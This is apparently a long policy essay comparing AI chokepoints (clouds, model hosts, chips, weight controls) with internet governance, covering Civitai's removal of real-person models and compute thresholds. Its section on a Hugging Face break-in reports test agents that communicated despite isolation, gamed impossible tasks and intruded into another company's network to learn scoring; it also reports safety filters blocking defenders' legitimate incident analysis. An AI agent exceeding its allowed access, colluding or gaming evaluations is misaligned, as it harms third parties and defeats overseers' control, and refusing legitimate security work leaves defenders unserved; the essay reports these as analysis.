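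### Europe's attempts to depend less on American clouds

European providers had only about 15 per cent of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. That April, shortly before the news about Khan, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, tried to reassure customers. He promised that the company would fight in court any government order to stop its cloud services in Europe, and would write this promise into contracts with European governments. The promise gives customers some protection against an order of doubtful legality, but it can't bind the US government, and a customer could be without service while the case went on.

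Some institutions have started to leave American providers. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German government company. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved about 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software, and France said in January 2026 that its civil servants would switch from Teams and Zoom to a French system by 2027.

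The European Commission has tried to help by changing what governments buy and how easily customers can leave. In October 2025 it opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services, scoring bidders on criteria including which country's laws apply to them and where their technology comes from. The EU's Data Act has required providers to make switching easier since September 2025, and bans switching charges from January 2027. The ban should help customers who rent storage or standard servers, but it does much less for those who have built their software around one provider's special features.

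American companies have responded by opening separate European clouds. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, which has local staff and is designed to keep running if its connection to the rest of the world fails. That protects against a technical cut-off, but US courts can still issue orders to its American owner.

Email and office software are also easy to replace with good substitutes. But a European cloud company that wants to offer AI computing still has to buy most of its chips from Nvidia. Since November it has also needed the US government's permission before using about 760 of them to serve a Chinese customer, even if the chips, the staff and the company are all in France.

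## Sites that host AI models

A site that hosts AI models gives out copies, which keep working on other people's computers whatever the site does later. It therefore can't end access to a downloaded model the way a cloud provider can end a customer's access to its chips. The best-known hosting site is Hugging Face, an American company that hosts many kinds of models. Civitai, also American, specialises in image generators, and ModelScope is a Chinese site that Alibaba launched in 2022.

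### What a host does

A model is a set of files, mostly its weights. A host offers four services around them:

| Service | What users get | How easily they could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A page from which anyone can download the files | Easily, since any file-sharing service will do |
| Search | Names, tags, sample output and popularity rankings | With difficulty, because publishers and users go where the others are |
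| Version history | A record of changes and a fixed address for the newest version | With difficulty, because other software fetches files from that address |
| Running on request | A way to use the model without a suitable computer | Fairly easily, if another company runs the same model |

A host becomes a chokepoint mainly because people search it for models and programs fetch models from its fixed addresses. Before Hugging Face, researchers posted models all over the web, and others struggled to find them. The company also publishes Transformers, a free software library that can fetch a model from its site by name and run it. If Hugging Face removes a model, programs that fetch it this way fail until someone edits them or supplies a saved copy. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reported more than 4 million downloads of Transformers a month and called the site a potential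 "chokepoint" for AI policy.

Hugging Face had over 300,000 model pages in August 2023, passed one million in September 2024 and reached two million about a year later. ModelScope had about 70,000 models in mid-2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 231,252 models on Civitai on 19 January 2025. Of these, 9,948 were complete image generators and the rest were adapters, small files that change what a generator produces, for example by making it draw a particular person. The most popular adapter had 594,253 downloads, which is not a count of users because one person or program may download a file many times.

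### Early decisions about what to remove

Hugging Face had no content policy for models in 2022, when the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. He had trained it on more than 130 million posts from a hateful forum, and then let it post over 30,000 messages there. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested keeping the model online but adding more warnings and removing the features that let beginners run it with a click. Staff later blocked it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" that others might use to study or detect hate speech.

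Gorwa and Veale think models are harder to moderate than videos or posts. A model can reproduce illegal material from its training data, so it is partly content, but most of the harm depends on what someone later does with it, which the host can't see. Hosts have therefore often preferred milder measures than removal, such as turning off the online demo, requiring a login, or leaving the model out of rankings.

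In 2023, Hugging Face took down a model that could make China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political use. The company at first concealed who had complained, but after press coverage said it was the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were behind the complaint. If they were, and Hugging Face knew it, the removal would be a case of capture, with the licence as the pretext. GitHub, which hosts software, received similar requests from a Beijing industry body in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

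Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no rules. In 2023 it banned sexual images of real people, but it kept hosting adapters that imitated real people and others made for pornography. It reportedly had fewer than ten employees. It relied on uploaders to declare when a model showed a real person, and a human then reviewed the model's images. Some users responded to the new rules by downloading every celebrity model they liked. In April 2024 Civitai began offering private storage that let users keep access to models after the site deleted them.

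### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

By January 2025, 33,804 of Civitai's adapters, or 15 per cent, carried the site's tag for a real person. To find out who these people were, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify them. They kept a result only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the person's gender. After merging duplicates, they had identified 8,243 people, of whom actors were the largest group. The method can't identify people without a public record, so it provides little evidence of how many adapters imitated someone's classmate or former partner.

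Payment companies then forced the change that critics had sought for two years. In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor. On 20 May it announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd, and Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) adds that the processor left a day early without warning.

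On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. *Policy Update* (2025) calls this a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. That October Civitai turned its site for non-sexual content into a separate platform that accepted card payments, and left sexual content on the main site (Civitai, 2025).

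The payment companies had the same power over Civitai that they had over sellers of counterfeit goods, and the same objection applies, because no court or legislature decided what to ban. The ban covered harmless pictures as well as sexual ones. Under it, Civitai removed at least two models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had suggested a narrower rule, under which a host would ask for evidence that the person depicted had consented. That would have been fairer to people who want a model of themselves, though it would not have protected satire. But the total ban was better than what it replaced, because Civitai had shown for two years that it would not enforce a narrow rule, and most of the models imitated women who had no say.

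### Where the removed models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This is more than the January count, probably because the site was growing and some models lacked the tag. Users had begun organising to save the models earlier in May, when Civitai first hinted at changes. Advance notice lets honest customers find another certificate authority when a browser maker removes theirs, but in Civitai's case it gave people time to copy the models.

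Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models with each file's hash, which identifies its exact contents. The reporter looked up the hashes in an index the archivists had built and in July 2025 found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of those deleted. This is a minimum for the number that survived, because it leaves out other sites, private copies and anything missing from the index. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions.

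Two studies from 2026 measured the problem more broadly. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosts with 99 keywords and used GPT-5 to sort the results by their descriptions. They found 23,947 image models that their publishers advertised for harmful purposes, counting versions and copies separately. They defined "harmful" as anything that at least one major host prohibits or restricts, including copyright infringement and some ordinary nudity. About 41 per cent of the models had copies on another host, and about 12 per cent (some 2,900) remained available through an archive after the original host had banned them. Only 935 of the models imitated real people, so these percentages describe banned models in general better than they describe deepfakes.

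In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected links from an anonymous forum where people request fake sexual images, and found 1,451 sexual AI models. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63 per cent of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. This figure is much higher than 12 per cent partly because forum users have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone. It shows that people still use removed models, but not that 63 per cent of removals fail.

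### Why a removal can't recall copies

A host can delete its own copy of a model but not the copies its users have downloaded, and any of those users can upload the model again. As with break-ins at certificate authorities, many small risks add up to a large one. If, for illustration, each person who downloads a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of uploading it elsewhere, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent after 100 downloads, 63 per cent after 1,000, and close to certainty after 10,000. An organised archive raises the risk further because one person can copy thousands of models. Speed matters because the risk grows with each download, which also supports the advice of Cui and colleagues that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

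Removal still makes a model harder to find. The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them, and a user had to know about the separate index. That keeps out people who might have found the model by chance, but does little to stop a committed group.

It also makes a model harder to use. Civitai's visitors could generate images on the site, while someone with a downloaded copy needs software and a suitable graphics card. Cui and colleagues estimate that a common image generator needs 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have, and that a video generator needs 24. Other companies remove some of this difficulty by running models for customers over the internet. Wang and colleagues found two that ran 3,930 of the harmful models.

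A removed model also stops improving, at least in public. An adapter works only with the generator it was made for or a closely related one, so it becomes dated as people move to better generators. Its maker can train a new version, but has to distribute it without the ratings, comments and income that the old host provided.

Removing 50,000 adapters did more for actresses than for private individuals, whose abusers can use newer tools that work from a single photograph, with no adapter for the victim. In the forum study, 56 per cent of the fake sexual images and videos showed people who were not celebrities.

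Hugging Face could have done more about the copies. Their names hid them from people searching the site, but the company could have found them by comparing its files with the list of hashes the reporter used. Matching would have missed some copies, because even a slight change to a file changes its hash, but it would have caught thousands of unaltered ones with little effort. Hosts could share such lists and let uploaders appeal, since one host's mistakes would spread to all the others.

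### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR traced the episode to impossible test tasks, which led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

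Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. METR had better evidence, because its investigators could examine the agents' recorded reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a goal from the agents' actions. However, METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI tools they considered often unreliable.

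Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported access to internal datasets and to credentials that its services used. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days. The agents got into the company's internal network and the system that holds its source code. The only customer content they read was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test.

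Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or application, and it verified that its published software was clean. This is reassuring about what users received in July, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) points out that finding no altered release doesn't prove the agents couldn't have made one. This was also not the first intrusion. In 2024 the company warned that someone might have obtained secret keys belonging to applications on its site (Dataconomy, 2024).

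Relying on one source puts users at risk. If an intruder replaced the files of a popular model, the software of companies that use it would download the altered version automatically, so the intruder would not need to attack those companies. Comparing the file with the hash on the host's page would not help if the intruder could change the page too. Users can reduce the risk by keeping a copy of a version they have tested, or by setting their software to request that exact version instead of the newest. They then have to decide when to install corrections.

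### What a signature on a model proves

Model signing lets a user check a file without relying on the host. It takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key and releases it with the model.
3. The user's software computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.
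4. It checks that the signature belongs to the publisher the user expected.

If an intruder at the host changes even one weight, the third step fails. If the intruder writes a new list to match, the fourth step fails, unless the intruder also has the publisher's key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for this in April 2025. Publishers can have the tool record each signature in a public log, much as certificate authorities do with website certificates, so they can notice signatures they didn't make.

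A signature, like a website certificate, proves origin but not safety. A criminal can get a valid certificate for a fraudulent shop, and the maker of an abusive Civitai model could sign it. If a publisher trained harmful behaviour into a model, by accident or on purpose, the signature would confirm that the user had received that exact model but wouldn't reveal the behaviour.

Browsers automatically check a website's certificate against the address the user is visiting. Most people who download models have no comparable protection. In May 2026 Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a security company, described a page on Hugging Face that impersonated OpenAI, rose to the top of the site's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads before its removal. The files installed a program that stole passwords. The impostor didn't need to break into Hugging Face. Signing the files wouldn't have protected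 users who didn't check whose signature it was, since the impostor could have signed them under another name.

Hugging Face could close much of this gap by checking signatures itself and warning users about files that fail. It would then have to decide whose identity to accept, as browser makers do, and users would again be trusting the host. It would be better for software on the user's computer to check signatures, because that check would keep working during a break-in at the host.

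### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration created a short-lived export control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms from the United States and close allies. The rule exempted published weights.

A rough formula shows how high that threshold was. Training takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token, or piece of text, that it processes. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

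6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. The control was aimed at a handful of very expensive models, and a developer with efficient methods could have stayed below it.

The control was part of the wider export plan that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule on cloud access formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. The removal changed little in practice because nobody had enforced the control, but it left the United States with detailed export rules for AI chips and none specifically for the AI models trained on them.

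That gap is the best argument for controlling closed weights. A country that can't buy enough chips to train a leading model could use one that somebody else trained, and the files would fit on a few hard drives. Only a few developers have such weights, so a regulator could supervise them all. A licence requirement would also have given officials a say before a developer stored its best model in a foreign data centre, where local staff or the local government might gain access to it.

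The export licence requirement would not have stopped theft, which is the most likely way for a rival state to get closed weights. Developers already have strong commercial reasons not to give them away. The requirement would mainly have affected lawful transfers to data centres abroad, which companies use to serve foreign customers. Rules on how developers must protect their weights, at home and abroad, would address theft more directly. Dropping the export control was therefore defensible, but the government should have replaced it with security requirements.

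### Should governments restrict open weights?

Open weights are a harder case because their publishers give them to everyone. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

The case for restrictions is that nobody can withdraw published weights or supervise their use. For example, on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, their detection software attributed 42 per cent of the fully synthetic sexual images to the Stable Diffusion family of open models, and two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open model from Alibaba. Wan's developers had reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, but other people can retrain an open model to restore abilities that filtering removed.

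The Hugging Face break-in supports the other side of the argument. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the attack records looked like an attempt at hacking. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial ones. Providers could also solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. But defenders may not have time to request approval during an attack, and no provider can switch off a model running on their own computers.

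An American ban would also have limited reach. It could stop American developers from publishing and make Hugging Face delete its copies, but ModelScope could still offer Chinese models, and existing copies would keep working. Law-abiding American companies would lose the models first. Governments are more likely to succeed if they act before publication, by requiring tests of the most capable new models and delaying the release of any that would give substantial help to people planning serious attacks. After publication, a host can still remove a model from search, stop running it and block known copies. These steps are worth taking for abusive image models, even though the host can't recover files people have already downloaded.

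## Where AI bottlenecks resemble internet chokepoints and where they differ

Refusing a company AI chips looks much like refusing a website a certificate, but refusals differ in how quickly they take effect and in what the refused party can do next. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | Who controls it | What they can refuse | How fast it takes effect | Can they undo it? | How abuse comes to light | Failure so far |
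|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS root | ICANN, under US law | A top-level domain's place on the list | About two days | Yes | Anyone can read the list | None, though Russia has a substitute in reserve |
| Website certificates | Four browser makers | Trust in an authority | Hours in an emergency, usually months | Yes | Public logs, if someone checks them | Compromise (DigiNotar) |
| Registries | AFRINIC; ICANN for .org | Addresses; a change of owner | Years, if the holder sues | Yes | Lawsuits and members' complaints | Attempted capture |
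| National blocking and substitutes | Regulators and rights holders | Visits to a website | 30 minutes in Italy | Yes, but most address blocks stay | A leaked list and outside researchers | Leakage (Italy), fragmentation (Russia) |
| Chip export controls | US Commerce Department | New chips | At the next shipment | Yes | Inspections, trade records and journalists | Leakage |
| H200 licences | US officials, then Beijing | Permission to sell or import | At the next shipment | Yes | Congress published the records | Partial capture (the payment), partial fragmentation |
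| Controls inside chips | Nvidia, perhaps governments later | Nothing yet | Seconds to months, depending on the design | Yes, in most designs | No tested method | None yet |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller firms | Service to a customer | Hours | Yes | Customers and the press | Leakage through rentals |
| Model hosts | Hugging Face, Civitai and others | New downloads | At once | Yes, but they can't recall copies | Researchers and journalists | Leakage, compromise (Hugging Face) |

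How quickly a company refuses service is a poor guide to whether the refusal works. Italian providers block a football stream within 30 minutes, but viewers get around the block by changing a setting. Google takes months to remove a certificate authority from Chrome, yet the authority loses its website business because its customers need Chrome to accept their certificates every time someone visits their sites. A cloud customer also depends continuously on its provider, while a chip buyer needs the seller's permission only once.

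### The argument from analogy

The case for governing AI through its bottlenecks, as others have governed the internet, rests on five premises:

1. A few organisations run the bottlenecks.
2. A legitimate body can control access to them.
3. That body can see violations.
4. It can refuse access to violators without harming everyone else.
5. Substitutes are slow to arrive.

The first premise is the best supported. One company makes the most advanced lithography machines and another makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, whereas browsers in 2011 trusted some 600 certificate authorities. But an industry can be concentrated without everybody having to depend on it. In a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld argues that the DNS had "a single canonical root that everyone needs", while language models have no equivalent. People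 can copy a model's weights, retrain them and run them independently. He is right about models already published, but a company that wants to train a better one still needs thousands of chips, which come from very few factories.

A controller's legitimacy depends partly on who is subject to its decisions. An elected government imposes US export controls under an act of Congress, while Google's list of trusted certificate authorities has no such democratic basis. But the export controls also affect people who can't vote in the United States, such as the owner of a Malaysian data centre.

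The history of encryption shows how much controls depend on the consent of the people they restrict. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes how the US National Security Agency tried and failed in the 1970s to stop public funding of cryptography research. In 1979 the agency began discussing its concerns openly with academics, who accepted a limited security review of their work. That agreement broke down over the next two decades, as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption. The government dismantled most of its export restrictions within a few years of a critical report by the National Academies in 1996. Chip controls could lose support the same way if allied companies come to see them as a burden imposed for American benefit.

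The third premise holds for buildings better than for what happens inside them. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten types of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose cloud providers run 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are undeclared AI training, and the software misjudges 5 per cent of each kind. It flags 95 of the 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only

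95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent

of its warnings are correct. Inspectors could still work through 590 jobs more easily than 10,000. But the tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically measured how the software performs when customers disguise their work. A false website certificate is much easier to recognise, because the website's owner knows that it never asked for one.

AI controls meet the fourth premise better than internet controls do. Removing .ru from the root would have hurt Russian critics of the war, and one Italian block on a shared address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable. Refusing chips to one company leaves everyone else's chips running. But it is hard to find out who a company really is. Megaspeed, for example, was Singaporean on paper. Cloud providers can be the most selective, because they can cut off a single account and restore it if they were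 wrong.

Substitutes arrive slowly in both fields, but for different reasons. An internet substitute can be built quickly but takes a long time to gain acceptance. Russia opened its own certificate authority within weeks of invading Ukraine, but foreign browsers would not accept it. A competitive AI chip takes years to design and manufacture, but a Chinese developer can use one without foreign recognition and only has to adapt its software. Control over chips could therefore look secure for years and then weaken quickly once Chinese factories can make enough good ones.

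No part of the AI supply chain meets all five premises as well as Chrome's list of trusted certificate authorities does. Lithography machines come closest on two of them, since supply is concentrated and substitutes are slow to develop. Cloud services come closest on the ability to refuse particular customers. Published model weights meet almost none of the premises.

### Shared systems and scarce goods

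A shared DNS root becomes more useful as more people rely on it. If ten countries of equal size use one root, people in 45 pairs of countries (10 × 9 / 2) can reach each other by name. If one country leaves, 36 pairs remain. Losing a tenth of the members removes a fifth of the connections, and each of the other nine countries loses one. By contrast, if ten countries share 1,000 chips equally and one can no longer buy any, the other nine can have 111 each instead of 100.

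This gives DNS users and chip buyers opposite interests. Businesses that rely on the DNS have a reason to defend its neutrality because they want to reach customers everywhere. American companies that are short of chips have a reason to support export limits, and the H200 rule protects them by requiring that sales to China delay no US order. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly distinguishes knowledge, which many people can use at once, from the most advanced computing power, which they have to compete for. So the community that restrains ICANN has no natural counterpart among chip buyers. The main commercial opponents of exclusion are the sellers, who want revenue.

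Internet bodies also mostly try to keep a service running, while AI controls are mostly meant to deny one. IANA's rules for replacing the manager of a country's domain require the successor to keep existing registrations working, and Chrome's cut-off dates spare websites that already have certificates. If such a body fails, users usually notice. But nothing visible happens when an export control succeeds or when smugglers evade it without getting caught. Officials therefore need another way to measure failure, since they can't rely on users' complaints as internet operators do.

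A third difference is that a browser maker can withdraw or restore trust in a certificate with an update, while nobody can recall a published model. A regulator can therefore reverse a mistaken delay but not a mistaken approval. This supports a stricter test before publication than browser makers apply to a new certificate authority, at least for models that could do severe harm. Chips are an intermediate case, because a government can't easily recall them but they lose value as better ones appear.

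### Is the internet the right precedent?

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and considers the internet a useful model only for AI that poses minimal risks. The early internet posed no obvious threat to human life, so the US government could pay for research, become a customer and leave the standards to engineers. That independence allowed the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of those standards, to once refuse an official request to make lawful surveillance easier.

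Vermeer finds the nuclear precedent more useful for AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical equipment. Dozens of countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Governments also tried to protect the scientific knowledge, but they could not recover a secret once it leaked. Their most useful controls were on things inspectors could find, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

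US export controls on encryption are a warning for anyone who wants to control software or model weights. Determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weaker "export-grade" versions left security flaws that outlasted the rules. In 2023, researchers were still finding related weaknesses in a radio standard that emergency services use.

Vermeer's fourth precedent applies to risky technology that is cheap to develop. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some genetic experiments until they agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. The pause held because the field was small and its members agreed about the danger. AI developers are more numerous, compete for much more money and disagree about the risk, so a voluntary pause would be harder to sustain.

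This comparison is sensible about chips and weights but a little unfair to the internet, because it concentrates on the early network and its open standards. By 2011, a break-in at a certificate authority could expose dissidents to their government, and browser makers responded with public logs and credible penalties. That part of internet governance developed under real danger, so its lessons also apply to risky AI.

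### How long will compute stay decisive?

A limit on computing power loses force as developers learn to do more with less. To measure progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

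score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises for that benchmark. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the results together puts models from different years on one scale, even if they have no benchmark in common. The scale predicted scores on most well-covered benchmarks fairly well, but a single number can't capture every skill. The researchers found that Claude models did better than predicted on one coding benchmark and worse on a geography test with images.

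Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computing power. Ball (2025) gives a similar rate of about 400 per cent a year, or fivefold, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to Anthropic's own figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Public estimates of their training compute had generally been too high.

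Suppose a model at that level takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls sixfold each year. After *t* years it is

10^26 / 6^*t*

The US rule on cloud access lets a Chinese customer rent up to 759 H100 chips in a data centre without triggering the licence requirement. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with its V3 model, that customer would need this long:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Training time on 759 H100s |
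|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 13 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 2 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 4 months |

The calculation assumes that the customer learns the new methods, which leading developers try to keep secret, and that these methods work as well on a small cluster as on a large one. If either assumption is wrong, the customer could need years longer. At a threefold annual gain, getting down to V3's level would take about three years instead of two. The pace could also increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

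Fixed legal thresholds for training compute are already becoming outdated. The Biden administration's abandoned control on model weights applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered most of the Claude models from 2026. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 to keep up with the growth in training compute. Kaplan's figures are a good reason to reject that recommendation. But if the sixfold trend continues, in about 15 months a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today could fall below even the present EU threshold.

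In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. The figures cover only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 operations plausible for one of them. That reply is fair for 2026, but a sixfold annual gain would offset a threefold difference in only about seven months.

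How much efficiency gains weaken a limit on computing power depends on the limit's purpose. If the United States wants to stay ahead, they are less of a problem, because a country with ten times as many chips keeps that advantage when everyone's methods improve. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it to test new ideas. Small delays also matter for this purpose because the leading models are close together. Ho and colleagues found the ten best within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the leaders gained 0.55 units a year, a gap of roughly four months. If the aim is instead to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, a fixed limit on computing power only postpones the problem.

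Limits based on measures other than compute are also difficult to design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* explains why Anthropic considers that insufficient. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, because later training with rewards had improved them. A limit on pretraining could push developers to rely more on the later stage, which has its own safety risks. Kaplan would rather have independent evaluators inside the companies test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Those are better measures of danger, but they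 lose the main advantage of measuring compute, since an outsider can count chips without the developer's help.

### The best case on each side

Sceptics can accept that chips are concentrated today and still doubt that this justifies a system of control. Ball argues that export controls tend to expand. Washington began by restricting a narrow set of products for one country, but each restriction led to workarounds, and within about two years it was proposing rules for large data centres around the world. Meanwhile China invested more in its own chips, and once it can make good ones, the controls stop working. Datysgeld adds that open models can already do a great deal on an ordinary graphics card. In his view, governments can decide who operates openly at a large scale, but not who has the basic capability. Milton Mueller warned about the root servers that if Americans treat shared infrastructure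 as a national asset, other countries will want their own. His warning fits chips even more closely.

Advocates of compute governance reply that the alternatives are worse, because nobody can count ideas or recall model weights. If governments ever need to stop a dangerous project, they argue, chips are the most practical place to start. Barnett and Scher want countries to build this "Off Switch" before agreeing on whether to use it. They compare it with three other futures: a US national project, light regulation, and rivals who threaten to sabotage each other. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in the first two and medium in the third. These ratings are their own judgement, but someone who thinks the danger is small could still want the option of stopping.

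Ball, a sceptic, gives the advocates some support. He concedes that the chip controls "worked reasonably well" and seem to have held back China's AI industry, although he expects them to backfire in the long run. The two positions are compatible if the controls are a way to gain time. The advantage exists now but probably will not last, so governments should plan for its end. Secure meters inside chips might take five to eight years to develop and spread, which could be too late to enforce a limit set today. Inspections, tests of finished models and better protection for developers' methods could start much sooner.

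### Three checks or one

Governments can also combine several imperfect controls. Suppose the exporter, a licensing official and a cloud provider each check a buyer, and each stops 70 per cent of illicit orders. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent. But suppose all three look up the buyer in the same company register. A shell company that deceives one will deceive the others, and 30 per cent get through, eleven times as many. If the checks fail together in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the result is

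(0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.027) ≈ 0.16

or 16 per cent, about six times the share that gets past three independent checks.

Checking the same register a fourth time would add nothing. A different kind of check, such as one on the chip's location, would cut the 30 per cent that gets through to 9 per cent if it also stopped 70 per cent of what reached it, or to 18 per cent if it stopped only 40 per cent. DigiNotar made the same mistake when it protected all eight of its certificate servers with one password. Suppliers that relied on Megaspeed's Singaporean papers would likewise all have reached the same answer. A location check would not have depended on those papers, though it can't detect remote use.

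### A public log of chip transfers

Certificate Transparency is the most promising internet design to copy. Ansari mentions proposals for chip registries, and a log built on the same principle could work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer records the identity of each chip when it leaves the factory.
2. At every later sale, the seller and the buyer both sign an entry.
3. Officials compare the entries with customs records, inspections and the chips' replies to location checks.
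4. Manufacturers refuse repairs, updates and new orders to owners whose entries don't match.

Double signatures would have helped with Megaspeed, because Nvidia understated sales through its partners by 50,000 chips when it reported them to officials. A log of those sales would have exposed the discrepancy without a journalist's investigation.

The fourth step is necessary because chips have no equivalent of a browser that rejects anything missing from the log. This step would be weaker than a browser's refusal, since a chip keeps working without updates. A website's owner wants to find false certificates in its own name, but nobody is personally harmed when a chip disappears, so officials would have to search the log themselves or pay others to do it. A fully public log would also reveal each company's purchases to its rivals. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of chips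 in each country and show the owners' names only to officials and approved auditors.

The log would record who has the chips, but not how they use them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its sample disclosure, 64 per cent goes to research on new capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers. The paper then proposes capping the research share, and roughly estimates that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI by a year. That estimate is uncertain, but the disclosures would be useful even without a cap, because governments now have little independent evidence of how companies use their chips.

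### Several enforcers with narrow mandates

Four browser makers decide separately which certificate authorities to trust, so a careless authority can't survive by persuading just one of them. A similar system for chips would require approval from several governments, such as those of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, each home to a company that the supply chain depends on.

The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose a lobby has an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each of three licensing bodies. If all three must approve a sale, the lobby has a 0.1 per cent chance of being able to push through a bad one, but a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^3) of being able to block a harmless one, because blocking takes only one body. If two votes out of three decide, both chances are 2.8 per cent. Unanimity suits the most dangerous exports, where a wrong approval does much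 more harm than a wrong refusal, while a majority is better for ordinary ones. Neither rule helps much if the bodies aren't independent, and Washington's pressure on the Dutch government over ASML suggests that they might not be.

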